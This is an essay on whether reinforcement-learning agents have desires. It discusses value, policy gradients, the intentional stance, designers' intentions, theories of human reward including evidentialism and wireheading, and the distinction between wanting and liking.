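A policy-gradient agent stores a rule for choosing actions and need not store any values. Some researchers therefore prefer such agents as models of animals, since the evidence that brains represent values is disputed. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that these agents still need values in order to learn. The direction in which the policy improves is

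∇J = E[Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s)]

where J is the policy's expected return and Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s. REINFORCE estimates Q by adding up the rewards that the agent went on to collect.

The immediate reward can't replace Q in this formula. When the five-cell robot goes from cell 3 to cell 4 and on to the charger, its first move earns 0. An update based on that 0 would make the move no more likely, but the return after the move is 0.9, so the correct update makes it more likely. Reward and value are the same only when each choice has no effect on later rewards, as in many laboratory experiments. Fox and Loewenstein suspect that these experiments have misled people into thinking that policy-gradient methods learn from reward alone.

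Fox and Loewenstein describe values as "volatile" in methods where the agent discards them after each update. Q-learning instead stores values and works out its policy from them whenever it acts. Fox and Loewenstein conclude that the agent is the entire algorithm, not just the network or table it stores.

That conclusion fits animals, which keep learning, better than it fits a policy network that has finished training. If a desire requires a value, the network must have lost its desire when the training program stopped, even though it behaves exactly as before. Or perhaps only the training program ever had the values. Fox and Loewenstein show that value helped form the network's habits, but this doesn't imply that the finished network represents value.

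### The pattern of behaviour

Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, on which Sutton bases his standard for having a goal, avoids the question of which component holds the desire. An observer who takes this stance asks what a system ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. If the predictions are reliable and reveal a pattern that other descriptions miss, Dennett counts the system as having those beliefs and desires. Someone playing a chess program can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win, without knowing whether it stores values, stores a policy or searches ahead.

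The stance is less helpful when two desires predict the same behaviour, as wanting the charger and wanting to go right do in the row of cells. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, adds that an observer can't infer preferences from choices without assuming which options the agent distinguishes. Her example is Masha, an atheist who grew up in a religious Jewish home. Masha no longer believes in keeping meat and dairy apart, but she still plans lunch by asking herself "meat or dairy?", where somebody else might ask "spicy or not?", and this affects what she eats.

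Aronowitz argues that Masha still holds some of her old values because they still shape how she divides up the possibilities. Aronowitz thinks that, for people, this division is part of valuing something. She accepts that it merely reflects the goal in some artificial agents whose designer chose the states to suit the task. The five-cell robot is probably one of these agents, but its states still limit what it can want. It perceives only its cell number, so it can't prefer a working charger to a dead one.

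Behaviour also does not distinguish the trained robot from a fixed program that always drives right. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, holds that having a goal requires a certain kind of history. He starts from Fred Dretske's account of agency, in which a bird that pecks at red pellets is acting if it does so because it has learned to connect pecking with an internal state that indicates red pellets. Dennett objected that evolution or design should be able to produce agency just as learning does. One reply is that thermostats would then be agents, and so would a plant whose flowers change colour at midsummer. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying by itself, but he grants Dretske the learning requirement so that he can focus on a different problem.

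The problem is that Dretske's account also counts AlexNet, a 2012 program that learned to label pictures, as an agent. AlexNet learned to answer "panda" because one of its internal patterns indicates pandas. Butlin denies that it pursues a goal, because its answers don't affect which picture comes next. He therefore adds the condition that the system must have learned to produce its outputs because of what they lead to later. The five-cell robot meets this condition, since it learned to move right from cell 3 because that leads to cell 4. In a later article, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin goes further and argues that systems that search ahead with a model of their environment can do something like act for reasons.

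If learning is necessary for having a goal, Butlin's account explains why the trained robot has one and the fixed program doesn't. The account is less useful for identifying that goal, because every rewarded trip to the charger was also a trip to cell 5 and a trip to the right.

### The designer

Perhaps the robot wants nothing, and its reward function only communicates what its designer wants. A shopping list likewise communicates what someone wants without having any desires itself.

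This answer works well for the unplugged charger. The robot gets its reward of 1 and its values are correct, so the trip is a failure only because the designer wanted a charged battery.

The view that the desire belongs to the designers works badly when a machine competently does something that nobody wanted. A simulated mouse that had always found cheese in one corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. What it had learned explains why it went there, but its designers' wishes don't. Rats are also a problem for this view, since they want food and have no designer.

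### Innate signals in people

People have no designer to write a reward function for them, so something else must assign their rewards. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, call this the "reward paradox". A video game gives its player points, but the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace reaches the brain as a sensation with no score attached, and the brain has to work out how good it is.

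de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk at UMass Amherst, argues that theorists expect reward in people to do two jobs. It has to be simple enough for innate signals to supply it, because it drives learning. It also has to be what people ultimately try to achieve. He doubts that any one thing can do both.

*Nativists* identify reward with innate signals, such as those from rich food, sex and injury. This view fits temporal-difference learning well, and the activity of dopamine neurons closely matches the temporal-difference error.

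de Font-Reaulx has two objections. The first is reductionism: if people ultimately want only these signals, then science and love are just ways to get more of them. The other is *wireheading*, which means producing the signal directly instead of through the things that normally cause it. If the signal is the goal, the best possible life would be to press a button that maximises it. But people regard compulsive scrolling on a phone, for example, as a problem, and can resist it when they think about it.

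Sripada makes nativism less crude by explaining how innate reward signals attach to new objects. For example, a boy watches the Detroit Lions, an American football team, with his father and friends. Their company and the players' athleticism are innately rewarding, and in time the team itself becomes a source of reward signals. This helps with the problem of reductionism, because his attachment to the team no longer depends on his friends being there. But if he still wants the signal itself, it doesn't solve the problem of wireheading.

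### Acquired goals in people

Juechems and Summerfield propose that people often aim at desired states, and that reward measures progress towards them. They start from hunger and thirst, where the body has a *set point*, a level that it tries to maintain. If δ is the distance between the present state and the set point, then

R = δ before − δ after

Suppose an animal is 4 units short of food and 3 short of water. Its straight-line distance from its set point is √(4² + 3²) = 5. A unit of food reduces the distance to √(3² + 3²), or about 4.24, so the reward is 0.76. The next three units give rewards of 0.64, 0.44 and 0.16. A unit of water at the start would have given only 0.53, because the animal needed food more. The same amount of food therefore gives different rewards at different times, without anyone supplying a score.

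Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people acquire similar set points for money, health or a career. A student who decides to become a lawyer has a reason to study for an exam instead of going out, without having to compare every possible future. Similarly, some taxi drivers go home once they have earned a certain amount, even on days when fares are plentiful.

In one brain-imaging study, people ran a virtual zoo whose earnings depended on the number of whichever animal it had fewer of, so two lions and six elephants earned the same as two of each. The players tended to restore the balance, and activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how much each choice restored it, regardless of how many animals there were. The brain data are suggestive, but the choices are weak evidence for set points, because keeping the numbers equal also earned the most money.

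Under the theory, people can want a career or a just society for its own sake, but it is hard to explain where such goals come from. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent adopts a goal because it expects reward from it. If reward is progress towards a goal, that explanation is circular, as Juechems and Summerfield admit. They suggest that people may derive complex goals from simple needs or copy them from others, but say they don't know. De Font-Reaulx calls the problem a regress, because learning a new ultimate goal would require an earlier one to learn from. He also doubts that a goal such as proving a mathematical conjecture could play the same role in learning as a signal from food.

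Juechems and Summerfield concede that not all behaviour serves a set point. Animals keep eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs, and people take another bite of dessert when they are full.

### Reward as evidence

de Font-Reaulx's own theory, *evidentialism*, gives the two jobs to different things. Reward signals drive learning, but what the mind aims at is *basic value*, a quantity that it estimates from those signals. He compares this to vision. Light on the retina changes a person's estimate of how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree and not about the retina. Other information can also change an estimate of value. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

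In his formal model, an unknown parameter θ fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of each move from state s to state s′ by action a. The agent never observes θ. After each move it receives a signal o, with probability P(o | s, a, s′, θ), and updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) ∝ P(o | s, a, s′, θ) × old b(θ)

The agent estimates value by averaging over every possible θ, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. The usual model of reinforcement learning is the special case where the signal and the basic value are the same number. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning has a similar structure, but the unknown quantity is what a person wants.

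Suppose that a new food is equally likely to be good or worthless. Good food produces a reward signal 80% of the time, and worthless food 20% of the time. After one signal the odds are 4 to 1 that the food is good, and after two they are 16 to 1. Now suppose the agent knows that it has taken a drug that produces the signal whatever it eats. The signal is then equally likely either way, so the odds don't change. This is why de Font-Reaulx thinks a rational evidentialist would not wirehead. It would only be giving itself misleading evidence, as if it had set up an optical illusion to fool itself.

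The agent's beliefs converge on the true θ if its model is well specified and the evidence doesn't systematically mislead it. de Font-Reaulx also shows that an agent can do without Bayes' rule and put the signal into the temporal-difference rule in place of reward. It is then sufficient that

E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ*(s, a, s′)

where θ* is the true parameter. The signal can be noisy, but its average has to equal the basic value of the move. Under this condition, an agent with a separate estimate for each state will learn the correct values. If a food's basic value is 0.6 and signals of 0.4 and 0.8 are equally common, the noise averages out. If basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, more experience won't correct the error.

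The two versions of the model differ on wireheading. The Bayesian agent can ignore a drug that triggers the reward signal because it represents what caused the signal. The temporal-difference learner doesn't represent the cause, so the drug raises its value estimates just as food would. Evidentialism therefore explains resistance to wireheading only in agents that represent where their signals come from.

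The hardest question for the theory is what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and denies that this commits him to objective values. He gives the example of Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness. We could explain everything Kurt does even if holiness did not exist.

That answer is enough to explain Kurt's behaviour, but the convergence results also require a true value for his estimates to approach. If nothing in the world is holy, there is no such value, and no signal can count as accurate or misleading. De Font-Reaulx's dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, suggests that evolution has probably tuned people to interpret these signals in ways that guide them towards what is good for them. This would make it possible for the estimates to be correct, but it requires a separate account of what is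 good for people.

A comment in the online discussion *reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values* raises a related problem with the example of a sadist who feels good when he hurts people but doesn't endorse hurting them, and avoids it. An evidentialist can say that the sadist's other evidence outweighs his reward signals. But to call his restraint correct, and not just stronger than his urge, the evidentialist again needs a fact about what is valuable.

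### Wanting without liking

A person can want something without enjoying it. *Liking, Wanting and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (Berridge and Robinson, 2016) distinguishes "wanting", a form of motivation that draws an animal towards a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of consuming it. Wanting depends on large and robust brain systems that include dopamine, while liking depends on smaller, more fragile systems and doesn't require dopamine. According to the theory, addiction amplifies wanting, so an addict may crave a drug more and more without enjoying it more. Wanting usually comes with a felt urge, but it can also occur without the person's awareness.

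Barto and Şimşek think that differences in a learner's values direct its behaviour much as wanting directs an animal's. The robot's values rise from 0.81 in cell 2 to 1 in cell 4, and it moves toward the higher values. The reward of 1 at the charger is a number used to correct an estimate, and that role gives no reason to think that the robot feels pleasure or anything else. De Font-Reaulx argues in his dissertation that even in animals it is empirically implausible to identify reward signals with pleasant or unpleasant experience.

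Some theories build feeling into desire. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, holds that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when imagining it. On his view, the robot wants the charger only if it can imagine being there and enjoy the thought, so we can't say that it wants anything until we know whether it can feel pleasure. On theories that locate desire in reward, learned values or behaviour, we can say that the robot wants to reach cell 5 and leave open whether it feels anything.
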